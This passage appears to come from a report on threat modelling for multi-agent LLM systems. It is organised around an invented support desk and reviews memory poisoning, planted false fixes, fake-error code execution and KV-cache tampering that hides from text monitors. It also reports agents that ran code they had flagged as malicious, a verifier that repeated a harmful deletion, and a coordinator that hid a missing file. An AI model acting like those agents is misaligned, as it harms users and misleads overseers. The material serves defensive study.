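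*Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) identifies further gaps. One is context confusion, where an agent works from text produced by several agents with different roles and has to tell their contributions apart. At the support desk, one memory search could return a customer's guess, the research agent's notes and a fix the coding agent has already tested, with little to distinguish them. Another is that OWASP's guide treats hallucinations (false statements made up by a model) as isolated events, although other agents may build on them. STRIDE has the same problem with honest errors.

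### What a control at one layer can detect

Chu objects to sorting threats by type of attack, because attacks with the same label can need different controls. Two of Chu's examples are a malicious email connector that secretly sent copies of messages to an outsider and a flaw in GitHub Copilot that let project files run code. Chu puts both under OWASP's older heading of insecure plugin design. But verifying the connector before installation could have stopped it, while the Copilot flaw called for isolating what the agent read from files.

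Chu's alternative, the Layered Attack Surface Model, has seven layers: the foundation model, the agent's reasoning, memory, tools, coordination between agents, the ecosystem of outside components, and governance. It includes a theorem that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another.

Let X*ᵢ* be the data in layer *i*, and suppose that a defence decides whether to raise an alert by looking only at X*ᵢ*. Suppose also that an attack places its content in a different layer *j* and leaves the probability distribution of the data in every other layer unchanged. Then

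Pr[alert | attack] = Pr[alert | no attack]

If an attack doesn't change the distribution of inputs a defence receives, the defence raises alerts equally often with or without the attack. For example, a filter that reads only incoming email is no more likely than usual to raise an alert when someone with the database password edits a stored fix.

However, the assumptions exclude many of the attacks that matter. A false fix that arrives by email passes through the tool layer before it reaches memory, so an email filter could catch it. Even an entry written directly into the database can do harm only by changing what some agent does. When the coding agent tries to add the attacker's package, the data in the tool layer also changes, and a check on new packages could block it.

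Chu acknowledges that the theorem does not cover attacks that cross layers or defences that read several layers, but he considers it useful because most deployed defences read only one. For the support desk, the theorem supports the narrower conclusion that the firm needs a control that reads the memory to detect an edit to a database entry before an agent retrieves it.

### How many threats analysts find

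A method may have the right categories and still produce poor results when people apply it. Researchers have tested this mainly with STRIDE.

Scandariato and colleagues observed 57 final-year master's students using STRIDE over three years. In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams analysed a digital publishing system with no security controls yet. In the third, 16 students analysed a similar system that already had controls on logins and permissions. The researchers concluded that STRIDE was not hard to learn but took a lot of time, and that the students missed many threats.

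In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022), 45 master's students analysed a home-monitoring system. Students using STRIDE per element found 2.5 correct threats an hour, against 3.57 for those using STRIDE per interaction. The difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers could not show that the two versions were equivalent either. In the original experiment, the per-element teams did better, though the only significant difference was in recall, the share of real threats a team finds. The evidence does not settle which version to use, although the per-interaction version looks better suited to shared memory.

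Mbaka and Tuma's students found fewer threats of repudiation and elevation of privilege than of the other four types. This may be partly because STRIDE's table applies these two categories to fewer kinds of element. However, the two categories cover untraceable memory entries and a stranger's influence over deployment, so a team analysing the support desk might well be worst at finding the threats it most needs to find.

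In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), a case study in the car industry, one team of professionals used STRIDE and another used eSTRIDE, a variant that starts from valuable assets and follows whole scenarios. The two teams worked at about the same speed.

| Result | STRIDE team | eSTRIDE team |
|---|---|---|
| Threats documented | 27 | 13 |
| Correct threats | 12 | 13 |
| Wrong threats | 0 | 0 |
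| Threats with too little information | 15 | 0 |
| Correct threats per hour | 3 | 2.6 |

More than half of the STRIDE team's entries identified neither an attack scenario nor a weakness, so the absence of wrong threats and the length of the list both overstate the quality of the analysis.

In a longer study also titled *Finding security threats that matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues again found that the two approaches produced the same number of threats in a given time, but participants who used eSTRIDE found twice as many high-priority threats. The study had only 15 participants, in two teams at each of two organisations, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. An advantage for eSTRIDE is consistent with the support desk, where the serious threats run along whole attack paths.

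None of these studies involved language-model agents. They indicate how fast people work and how much they can miss, but not how many shared-memory threats a team would find.

### How much published guidance covers

Nguyen and colleagues' March 2026 catalogue for multi-agent systems contains 193 main threats in nine categories. At the rates in Mbaka and Tuma's experiment, a team would need between 54 and 77 hours to find that many correct threats. Nguyen and colleagues wrote a technical description of such systems in 86 chapters and prompted a generative AI model to look for threats in each part, which produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed the candidates, and the researchers organised the results into the 193 main threats.

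They then scored 16 published security frameworks against each of the 193 threats. A score of 1 meant minimal guidance, 2 meant moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 meant a direct and specific way to reduce the threat. A framework counted as covering a threat if it scored at least 2. OWASP's agentic documents covered the most threats, 126 (65.3%).

That figure can overstate how much OWASP helps. Only 28 of the 126 threats scored 3, so OWASP offered direct and specific help with 14.5% of the full list.

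In other respects, the test put the frameworks at a disadvantage. Nguyen and colleagues required the model to explain how each threat differed from risks already documented for single models, including those in publications by NIST, the US standards institute. They then scored NIST's guidance against the resulting list. A list that leaves out what a framework already covers will make that framework look incomplete.

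Some of the threats are also poor tests of the frameworks. All 16 frameworks scored the minimum on five of the 193. One of the five is a catch-all for "other" ways of exploiting trust between agents, which no framework could address specifically. Three more concern two planning algorithms that many agent systems, including the support desk, do not use.

By the study's own definition of coverage, one framework covers 65.3% of all the threats, so it must cover more than half of those in at least one category. The claim in the paper's abstract that no framework covers a majority of the threats in any category is therefore wrong.

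The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how much any framework would miss in a real system. They do not apply to STRIDE, attack trees, PASTA or LINDDUN, which were not among the 16 frameworks, and MAESTRO was included only as part of OWASP's documents. The ranking of categories is somewhat more informative. Memory poisoning had the highest average score (1.578) and unpredictable agent behaviour the lowest (1.231), so an analyst can expect to find more published help with memory poisoning than with most other multi-agent threats, though much of it will be indirect.

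Listing a threat in a catalogue also does not show that anyone has carried it out. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* and looked closely at 22 that had tested attacks and published their materials. Memory attacks were among the most frequently tested, but mostly on single agents, where the same agent saves the planted text and later reads it.

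## What attacks through shared state have achieved

An attack through a shared store requires three steps: an agent saves the attacker's text, an agent later retrieves it, and that second agent acts on it. Published success rates cover different steps, and an attack that almost always gets its text into a store may still rarely change what an agent does. The rates also depend heavily on the access that researchers gave the attacker.

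### Planting entries through ordinary use

Some attackers need only the access that any customer has. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested an attack called MINJA on agents that keep one memory for all their users and look up similar past cases before answering. An attacker might try to make a medical agent answer questions about patient A with patient B's data.

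The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds false reasoning that connects A to B. The agent repeats the reasoning in its answer, and the system saves the question and answer together. The attacker then asks similar questions with less and less of the added text. The agent keeps producing the false reasoning because it finds its own earlier answers in memory and copies them. In the end, the memory holds normal-looking questions with false answers, which the agent retrieves when a genuine user asks about patient A.

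Dong and colleagues tried this on a shopping agent, a medical records agent and a general question-answering agent, all running GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's queries led the agent to produce the false reasoning for storage, and 76.8% of victims' later questions triggered it. The trigger rate ranged from 57.0% for swapping patients to 98.9% for swapping products in the GPT-4o shopping agent.

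These conditions favoured the attacker, because the memories started empty or nearly empty and the attacker sent about a quarter of all queries. When the researchers raised the number of honest queries from 25 to 100, success at swapping patients fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. Success at swapping medicines and products stayed above 80%, however, so a well-filled memory is not a dependable defence. The support desk resembles the tested systems in that anyone can email it and the intake agent saves what they write.

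Some memory systems store facts as a graph of linked items instead of separate notes. *ShadowMerge* (2026) describes how such a system can save a false link during one user's session and later use it as evidence when answering another user's question. The attack works only if the system extracts the link, attaches it to the right item and later retrieves that part of the graph.

An attacker need not be a user. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) planted text in web pages, emails, files and other content that an agent handles in its normal work. They ran 3,240 test cases on two personal agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the same model.

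| Result, averaged over types of attack | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| The agent saved the planted content | 34.3% | 66.7% |
| Saved content later influenced the agent | 17.4% | 64.7% |
| Both steps succeeded | About 5% | About 43% |

The last row comes from multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results. Most of the gap between the agents comes from their design. HERMES saves information more readily and puts its stored memory into the model's instructions at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent runs a search. The support desk's agents search the memory, as OpenClaw does, but its intake agent saves cases routinely, which is closer to HERMES, so neither agent's figure applies directly to the support desk.

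The type of text mattered too. When the planted text was a plausible false fact with no command, HERMES saved it in 64.5% of cases and OpenClaw in 8.3%. Such facts are also hard to filter. The best of four prompt-injection detectors flagged 84.4% of attacks with recognisable warning signs but only 42.5% of those without, a group that would include a false "known fix".

Dash and colleagues used only one model and excluded memories shared between users. For emails and web pages, they gave the agent the planted text, labelled as external, instead of letting it fetch the text itself. Their results therefore show how easily outside text can enter a memory, but not how often it then misleads a different agent. Gadgil and colleagues found that success and persistence varied a lot between systems, models and attackers' goals.

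Defences can act when an agent saves or reads an entry. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) reports that combining a policy on what the agent saves with a screen on what it retrieves sharply reduced the success of one memory attack without making the agent less useful. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) proposes a further check when a different agent reuses an entry, the step that matters most at the support desk.

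Torra and Bras-Amorós (2026) argue in *Memory poisoning and secure multi-agent systems* that ordinary security tools would stop some published attacks. A hash, a short fingerprint of the data, reveals whether someone has altered an entry, and a digital signature shows who wrote it. These would expose an intruder who edits the database, but not MINJA, where the agent itself writes and signs the false entry. Torra and Bras-Amorós acknowledge that poisoning through interactions between agents is much harder to formalise and prevent.

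### False claims that become team experience

*When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (Ahn and Chang, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that a shared memory adds to an attacker's influence. In its experiments, teams of three agents discuss a multiple-choice question in two rounds and then vote. If the team answers correctly, the full discussion is stored in its memory. For each new question, the system retrieves the three most similar stored discussions.

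One of the three agents is malicious and can take part in discussions but cannot edit the memory. While the team works on one question, this agent helps it reach the right answer and adds a false "correction" that applies only to a later question. Because the team succeeds, the memory saves the whole discussion, including the false correction.

Ahn and Chang compared this with an attacker who states the same false claim when the later question comes up. The table shows how often the team switched to the attacker's chosen answer on questions it would otherwise have answered correctly.

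| How the false claim reached the team | Reasoning questions | Common misconceptions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker states it in the discussion | 3.6% | 18.1% | 11.9% |
| It is in memory, and the attacker is absent | 22.9% | 60.2% | 49.3% |
| It is in memory, and the attacker points to it | 32.5% | 79.5% | 79.1% |

Agents were more likely to believe the claim when it came from memory, even after the attacker had gone. In one medical case, an honest agent recognised the problem with the drug that was the correct answer, but followed the stored guidance and chose another drug. Agents resisted best on reasoning questions, where they could work out the answer for themselves.

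A more selective memory system, G-Memory, cut the attack's success rate to between 22.2% and 39.5%, partly because it retrieved the poisoned discussions less often. An auditing agent that reviewed the discussions afterwards helped less on the medical questions, where it lowered the success rate with the basic memory only from 79.1% to 67.2%. The auditor would have needed specialist knowledge to spot the false claims.

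The attacker in these tests knew the later question in advance, which few real attackers would. The agents ran a small model, used no tools and took no actions, although a larger model showed the same overall pattern. The misconception questions had only two options, so any switch to a wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker. This inflates the figures in the middle column in all three rows, but the large difference between stating a claim and storing it remains.

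This matters for the support desk because closing a case shows only that the customer's problem went away. If the coding agent saves the whole case as a successful fix, every statement in the record gains credibility, including any that the customer made up.

*Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (Lazer, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that false memories could also influence agents built with LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw. In the test of long-term memory, 72 of the 156 records were false ones that the researchers had inserted themselves, so the test covered retrieval and influence but not how hard it is to get a false entry saved. The researchers point out that a false memory can change an agent's answer without anyone exceeding their permissions. A test that checks only for forbidden actions would miss this.

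### Control that passes through trusted agents

An attack that runs a command on the firm's servers is more serious than one that produces a false answer. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) shows how outside content can reach an agent that runs code. The user asks the system to open a web page or file. The content imitates an error message and falsely states that the system must run a file to read it. The agent that opened the page or file reports the error, and the coordinator tells the code-running agent to run the file.

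A coordinator is supposed to find another way when a step fails, and the attack exploits this. Each agent also receives its request from another agent. GPT-4o never complied when asked directly to run the attacker's type of code. When the request came through a malicious web page and other agents, systems using GPT-4o ran the code in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the framework and how it coordinated the agents. Standard prompt injections succeeded at most 1% of the time.

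Triedman and colleagues tested AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT with four models from 2024 and report average success rates of 45% to 64% for malicious web pages. But the rates they list for individual models average 49% to 77%, probably because they swapped AutoGen's averages for web pages and local files. Both ranges are high, but newer models may behave differently, and in every trial the user had asked the system to open something.

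In several individual runs, the coding agent wrote in its comments that the code was malicious but reported success to the coordinator, which then ordered it to run the code. In another, the researchers asked a system to describe a harmless file, and it explored the folder, found one of their attack files and ran it. The same could happen in the support desk's file workspace, because every agent can open every file.

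Later tests show that protecting each agent separately may not be enough. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) examines CaMeL, a defence in which a model plans an agent's actions from the trusted request alone, before outside text can affect the plan. The test system had a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent, all with this protection. Planted text did not change the plans of the coordinator or the database agent, but it reached the request from which the notification agent made its plan. That plan then included emailing the data to the attacker. This single counterexample shows that a team of protected agents can still be compromised, but it comes with no success rate.

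A second agent may not catch the first one's mistake either. In a case reported in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), a user asked for advice from a page that contained a hidden instruction to delete a file. The worker agent deleted the file. The agent assigned to verify its work fetched the same malicious page and carried out the same deletion, so it was not an independent check. The coordinator accepted both reports and gave the user a confident summary that did not mention the missing file.

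Stored approvals can also go out of date. In one of Lazer and colleagues' tests, an agent checks that a file path is allowed and saves the result, and the attacker then redirects the path to a private file before an agent reads it. The LangGraph version stores the approval in the shared run state. The tests exposed weaknesses of this kind and weaknesses in handovers between agents, but configurations with explicit permission checks and restricted file access blocked some attacks. At the support desk, a task marked "approved" would have the same weakness if another agent could change the code afterwards.

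### Fourteen ways in and four layers of defence

*Beyond Single-Model Injection*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports the broadest set of success rates. Its two researchers built a six-agent system that analyses financial documents, then tried 50 malicious inputs for each of 14 ways to attack it. They counted an attempt as successful if an agent did something outside its permitted role. Poisoning a document succeeded most often, at 48%, and changing the task through user input succeeded least often, at 16%.

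They then added four defences, separately and together. The table shows success rates for each group of attacks.

| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Manipulation of the coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with a record of origin | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filters at every agent's boundary | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
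| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Detection of unusual communication | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

No single defence worked well against all four groups, which is good evidence for using several. The paper reports that the full set of defences cut overall attack success from 31.2% to 4.2%. The 31.2% is the average over the 14 attacks, but the same calculation for the last row gives 3.2%, so the 4.2% is either a mistake or comes from a different method that the paper does not explain.

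Two of the separate results are puzzling. Signing almost eliminated attacks through messages, yet one of those attacks comes from a compromised agent, which could sign its own malicious message. The record of origin may have helped, but the paper attributes the drop to the signatures. The filters made no difference to attacks through messages, even though they check every message that enters or leaves an agent.

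The rates have other limits as guides to a current system. The three models tested date from 2024, and the paper gives the highest rate among them for each attack, so attacks would succeed less often against a typical model. The malicious inputs were also fixed, whereas a real attacker could adapt to the defences. The paper has no separate group for shared stores, so its figures for messages are the closest match to the support desk's task board, but unlike a message that an agent reads once, an entry on the board stays there.

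### Leaks between agents

Shared state can carry private information out of a system as well as malicious text into it. Yang and colleagues argue that a system can leak private information during a run even if its final answer looks safe. They cite AgentLeak, which measures leaks over the internal channels that agents use to coordinate, and OMNI-LEAK, which examines leaks that pass through a coordinator. A firm that checks only its replies to customers would miss a leak from one agent to another.

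The support desk could leak customer data through its research agent, which can both read past customers' details in the long-term memory and send web requests to outsiders. Protecting individual agents can help here. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* found that CaMeL blocked the OMNI-LEAK attack, because that attack depends on taking over an individual agent's plan.

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tried to calculate how leaks add up along a chain of *n* agents. Each agent *i* has a secret S*ᵢ* and passes an output O*ᵢ* to the next. They measure leakage by mutual information, written I, which is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If the secrets are independent and each agent's output reveals at most ε*ᵢ* bits about that agent's own secret, their theorem gives this limit on what the last output reveals about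 all the secrets:

I(O*ₙ*; S₁, …, S*ₙ*) ≤ Σ 2^(*n*−*i*) ε*ᵢ*

The limit doubles an agent's leak at every later step, so earlier leaks add more to it. With five agents and the same ε for each, the limit is 31ε. Asif and Amiri also found in experiments that longer chains leaked more.

The doubling is unnecessary if the agents' other inputs are independent of each other and of the secrets. A shorter argument then gives a limit of Σ ε*ᵢ*, because passing an output along cannot add information about an earlier secret. If the agents share other inputs, even the higher limit can fail. Suppose the first agent's secret is a single bit, and the agent outputs it either flipped or unchanged, depending on a random bit in a shared store. This output reveals nothing by itself. But a second agent that reads the random bit can recover the secret and pass it on, even though neither agent's output reveals anything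 about that agent's own secret.

Shared stores can let an agent link seemingly anonymous data to a person. A case number in the support desk's workspace may identify nobody, but an agent that can look up the number in long-term memory can connect it to a customer. Limits on each agent separately do not rule this out.

### Hidden state that a text monitor cannot read

The attacks so far leave text that a person or a monitoring program could in principle read. Some experimental systems let agents share a model's internal state instead of text. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results as large arrays of numbers called a key-value (KV) cache. One agent can pass its cache to another, which then doesn't need to read the original text.

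In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) studied teams of specialist agents that each hold part of the evidence. Each specialist sends a coordinator a short readable statement and its full cache. With a small model, the teams gave exactly correct answers to 22 of 65 questions, compared with 15 when the agents exchanged only text, although the statistical evidence for that gain is fairly weak.

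An attacker who controls a specialist can change the cache without changing the readable statement, so a verifier that reads the statements cannot detect the change. In the strongest attack, the attacker also had full access to the model and could calculate which changes would do the most harm. Correct answers fell from 21 to 5 out of 65. A check for abnormally large numbers caught cruder attacks but missed this one because the attacker kept the numbers within the normal range.

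A message authentication code, a checksum that only someone with a secret key can produce, did work. It accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 that someone had altered after a specialist sent them. It offers no protection against a compromised specialist, which can produce a valid code for a malicious cache. The support desk exchanges only text, so this attack does not apply to it, but it would if the firm switched to sharing caches to save time.

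### Disclosed flaws in real software

Experiments show how often attempted attacks succeed, while disclosed flaws show that an attack route existed in software people use. The flaws described earlier in LangGraph's saved run state, OpenClaw's logs and a live memory service are examples of the second kind of evidence.

These cases make the attack routes more credible, but they provide neither a success rate nor a count of attempts. An analyst rating the likelihood of an attack on the support desk needs to know both how often people try and how often they succeed, and the experiments measure only how often they succeed.

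### Which attacks researchers have studied

Yang and colleagues' review groups attacks on multi-agent systems into eight paths, which can overlap. The table shows how many works the review cites as representative of each path. Established works had passed peer review or received at least ten citations by the review's cutoff. Emerging works are mostly newer ones that met neither criterion.

| Attack path | Established works | Emerging works |
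|---|---|---|
| Inputs that become harmful when combined | 10 | 5 |
| Spread and persistence | 11 | 8 |
| Manipulation of routes and roles | 7 | 7 |
| Manipulation of group decisions | 13 | 10 |
| Steering agents towards other goals | Sparse: 4 on related questions | 3 |
| Leaks between agents | 11 | 4 |
| Misuse of delegated authority | 10 | 9 |
| Interference with shared resources and controls | Sparse: 1 with direct evidence | 2 |

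The counts measure research attention rather than danger. Researchers have most often studied how malicious influence spreads and how group decisions are manipulated, so there are several experiments on a false entry that passes from one agent to another. Even in this area, Yang and colleagues found far less work on recovery than on spread. The support desk would need to recover if it discovered that a six-month-old entry had influenced dozens of fixes.

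There is little evidence on steering, partly because steering is hard to define. An agent that changes its behaviour after reading another agent's notes may simply have learned something. To show a security failure, a study has to specify what the agent was supposed to protect or pursue, then show that other agents or stored text caused it to do something its instructions didn't allow. For example, months of customer complaints in memory might gradually lead the support desk's coordinator to favour speed over testing, but there is little research on how likely that is or how long it would last.

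CORBA is the only established work with direct evidence of interference with shared resources. In this attack, agents stop working and cause others to stop too. At the support desk, an attacker might send thousands of emails that fill the task board and delay every genuine case. An analyst could reasonably rate that risk as serious, but would have to base the rating mainly on knowledge of the firm's own system.

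## The case for rating risks High, Medium or Low

A firm often has to decide whether to run a system before anyone has data on attacks against it. The support desk is in that position, because nobody knows how often attackers will target a small booking company. People who favour tiers argue that an analyst can still sort the risks into High, Medium and Low, give a reason for each, and finish before the decision is due. A manager can challenge the reasons without knowing any statistics. The analyst also avoids claiming more precision than the evidence supports, as a guessed "14% chance per year" would.

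NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012) supports much of this argument. NIST warns that numerical assessments lose rigour when they hide subjective judgements. It suggests using verbal levels and just a few factors for a system that an organisation is only starting to consider. But it acknowledges that having few levels makes risks hard to rank, and that experts can reach very different results unless each level is clearly defined.

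### Five levels and a lookup table

NIST divides likelihood into two parts. The analyst rates how likely someone is to attempt the attack, then how likely an attempt is to cause harm. Both ratings use the same five levels, and impact has its own five-level scale.

| Level | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Very High | Almost certain | Several severe or catastrophic effects |
| High | Highly likely | A severe or catastrophic effect, such as major financial loss or being unable to perform a primary function |
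| Moderate | Somewhat likely | A serious effect: primary functions continue, but much less effectively |
| Low | Unlikely | A limited effect: primary functions are noticeably less effective |
| Very Low | Highly unlikely | A negligible effect |

One table combines the two likelihood ratings. For example, if an attempt is highly likely but only somewhat likely to do harm, the overall likelihood is Moderate. A second table combines overall likelihood with impact to give the level of risk.

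| Impact | Very Low likelihood | Low likelihood | Moderate likelihood | High or Very High likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very High | Low | Moderate | High | Very High |
| High | Low | Low | Moderate | High |
| Moderate | Very Low | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Low | Very Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Very Low | Very Low | Very Low | Very Low | Very Low |

The table gives impact more weight than likelihood. An almost certain event that does negligible harm is a Very Low risk, while a highly unlikely event with several catastrophic effects is a Low one.

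Each level also has a range on a scale from 0 to 100, and Moderate runs from 21 to 79. NIST explains that assessors assign its likelihood scores from evidence and judgement, and that the scores are not probabilities in the strict sense. It links the levels to frequencies only for accidents. An accident with a Moderate likelihood happens between one and ten times a year. An analyst could use that range to rate the likelihood that the research agent saves a wrong fix by mistake.

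### Averages and deadlines

OWASP's Risk Rating Methodology breaks likelihood into eight factors, each scored from 0 to 9. Four describe the attackers and four describe the weakness. The table applies them to a false "known fix" that an outsider plants in the support desk's long-term memory. The system and the answers in the table are invented.

| Factor | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' skill | Some technical skills | 3 |
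| Motive | Possible reward | 4 |
| Opportunity | No access or resources required | 9 |
| Size of the group | Anonymous internet users | 9 |
| Ease of discovery | Difficult | 3 |
| Ease of exploit | Difficult | 3 |
| Awareness of the weakness | Hidden | 4 |
| Detection of an attack | Logged without review | 8 |

The likelihood scores average 5.375. An average below 3 is Low, from 3 to just under 6 is Medium, and 6 or above is High, so the likelihood is Medium. Business impact is the average of four more scores: 7 for a significant effect on annual profit, 9 for brand damage, 5 for a clear breach of regulations and 7 for the exposure of thousands of people's data. These average 7, which is High. Medium likelihood and High impact give a High risk.

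If the analyst changes the motive from "possible reward" to "high reward", its score rises from 4 to 9 and the average becomes exactly 6, which makes the likelihood High and the risk Critical. One debatable answer out of twelve has changed the tier, and the size of the change depends on the five-point gap that OWASP put between the two answers. OWASP notes that people have debated for years how to weight attackers' skill, and it lists NIST's guide among several more established alternatives. It also accepts that in many workplaces, analysts can think through the factors without calculating anything.

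In MAESTRO's *Risk Scoring Methodology*, the analyst chooses one of four levels for severity (meaning impact) and one of four for likelihood, without averaging any factors.

| Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| Low: minor impact, with no meaningful data loss | Unlikely: needs a sophisticated attacker and several control failures at once |
| Medium: degraded service or limited data exposure, with workarounds | Possible: needs moderate skill or a single control failure |
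| High: exposure of confidential data, material financial loss or a long outage | Likely: a straightforward path exists, and the techniques are readily available |
| Critical: full system takeover, large-scale data breach or a safety failure | Very Likely: needs minimal skill, and attacks may already be happening elsewhere |

A matrix turns the two choices into a risk level with a deadline. A Critical risk blocks deployment or use until someone reduces it. A High risk needs a remedy within one or two sprints (planning periods of typically two weeks each). A Medium risk needs one within the quarter, and a Low risk needs one by the next scheduled review.

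The false "known fix" has Critical severity because it could put an attacker's code on the live servers, but its likelihood is harder to rate. An analyst could call it Likely because the only missing control is a person's approval before deployment. That would make the risk Critical. But MAESTRO also gives attacks that chain three or more vulnerabilities as an example of Unlikely, and this attack has to influence several agents. If the analyst rated it Unlikely for that reason, the risk would be High, and the firm could keep running the system for weeks while it worked on a fix.

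The OWASP and NIST matrices also differ. OWASP rates Medium likelihood with High impact as a High risk, while NIST rates it as Moderate. A report should therefore name the method used to assign each tier.

### Rating four surfaces

The following ratings use NIST's scales. They cover the next twelve months and assume an outside attacker who can send email but has no login. Harm that starts with an email and passes through a store counts under the store.

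| Surface and event | Will someone try? | Will an attempt do harm? | Overall likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer email: a message makes the intake agent reveal other customers' details | High: anyone can send one at almost no cost | Moderate: the agent can search past cases, but may ignore the request | Moderate |
| Long-term memory: an email plants a false "known fix" | Moderate: the attacker has to prepare for this kind of system | Moderate: the intake agent saves cases routinely, but the coding agent must find the entry and act on it | Moderate |
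| Task board: an email puts the attacker's request into a task | Moderate: this takes similar preparation | High: agents normally act on tasks, and no person approves them | Moderate |
| Saved run state: the coding agent resumes the intake agent's run and obeys an email in it | Low: an outsider cannot tell when an agent will do this | Moderate: the agent receives the whole email, but may ignore it | Low |

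An impact rating depends on which outcome the analyst considers. NIST lets organisations assume anything from the worst case to the best case, provided they state their choice. OWASP generally recommends the worst case. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, prefers the worst credible outcome. Someone who slips on a wet kitchen floor could die, but Talbot does not consider death a credible basis for rating the risk of slipping.

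| Surface | Worst credible harm | Most likely harm |
|---|---|---|
| Customer email | High: many customers' details leak, at major cost to the firm | Low: a stranger learns one customer's details |
| Long-term memory | Very High: the attacker's code steals data and stops the booking service | Low: the false fix fails, and a case takes longer |
| Task board | Very High: the attacker's code reaches the live servers in the same way | Moderate: an unwanted change disrupts bookings until staff reverse it |
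| Saved run state | Very High: the coding agent adds the attacker's package, which then goes live | Very Low: the agent repeats finished work |

Under NIST's definitions, the likelihood of harm covers harm of any size, so it stays the same whichever outcome the analyst chooses. Combining that likelihood with the size of the worst harm can exaggerate the risk. Talbot suggests treating a minor injury, a major injury and a death as separate risks with their own likelihoods. The last column below gives the worst credible harm its own likelihood, assuming that an attempt is unlikely to cause that harm through the first three surfaces and highly unlikely to cause it through saved run state.

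| Surface | Risk from worst credible harm | Risk from most likely harm | Risk from worst credible harm, using its own likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer email | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
| Long-term memory | High | Low | Moderate |
| Task board | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Saved run state | Moderate | Very Low | Low |

The definition of impact changes the order of the stores as well as their risk levels. The memory ties for first place in the first column but ranks below the task board in the second. If the firm could protect only one store, an analyst who wrote "High" without defining impact would have left out the assumption that most affected which one to protect.

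### What makes a tier defensible

A report that uses tiers should define each level and state the reason for each rating, the period it covers and the assumed attacker. NIST advises assessors to give reasons for their ratings because this makes the results easier to reproduce.

A likelihood rating depends on the period it covers. In the lecture slides *Scales*, Stølen (2021) asks "With respect to what interval?" beside a likelihood scale that runs from "Rare" to "Guaranteed". An attack with a 5% chance of succeeding each month has about a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in a year, if the months are independent. It could reasonably be rated "Unlikely" over a month and "Possible" over a year.

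The rating depends just as much on the attacker. Saved run state is a Moderate risk in the first column above because an outsider cannot choose when an agent resumes a run. An employee with the database password could edit the saved run directly. Even if the employee is unlikely to try, an attempt would be highly likely to do harm, so the overall likelihood rises to Moderate and the risk to High.

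Talbot recommends describing each risk by its consequence, the asset affected, the source of the threat and the event. A full entry for the memory might read: "The risk over twelve months is High on NIST's scales, rated for the worst credible harm. An outsider without a login emails a false fix, the coding agent adopts it, and the attacker's code runs on the booking servers. Likelihood is Moderate because the intake agent saves cases unchecked but the coding agent may not use the false fix." A colleague can dispute a particular part of that entry, which is difficult with "High" alone.

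This kind of discussion is central to Talbot's defence of risk matrices. He values them because they keep a workshop focused and present complex information quickly, but he thinks the discussion can be more useful than the rating. In one of his invented examples, assessors rate a kitchen accident "Unlikely", then raise the rating after finding more than seven cases in ten years of incident reports. A support-desk workshop would have no such history to consult, but it could still bring out facts that one analyst would miss, such as which error logs staff copy into the file workspace.

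Talbot accepts that matrices have limits, including the risk analyst Tony Cox's finding that they can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. His best reply is that a matrix should be only one input to a decision. For example, a leaking pipe may be a low risk but still worth fixing if a plumber costs little. His claim that no tool can reliably compare more than a small fraction of risks is less convincing, because he offers no evidence that the alternatives do as badly as matrices. Talbot helped build a commercial risk-assessment platform that lets users create matrices.

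### Questions that end in an action

The strongest modern version of the position drops the risk level altogether. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) comes from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws. As CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* explains, the analyst answers a short series of questions, and each combination of answers leads to an action. An organisation that runs the affected software answers four:

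- Is anyone exploiting the flaw, or has anyone published a way to do so?
- How exposed is the system to the internet?
- Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
- How much harm could it do to people and to the organisation's work?

The outcomes are Defer (do nothing for now), Scheduled (fix it in normal working time), Out-of-cycle (fix it sooner, perhaps with extra resources) and Immediate (use every available resource, and stop normal operations if necessary). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, describes its own version in *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*. Its four outcomes are Track, Track*, Attend and Act, and the last two involve progressively more senior staff.

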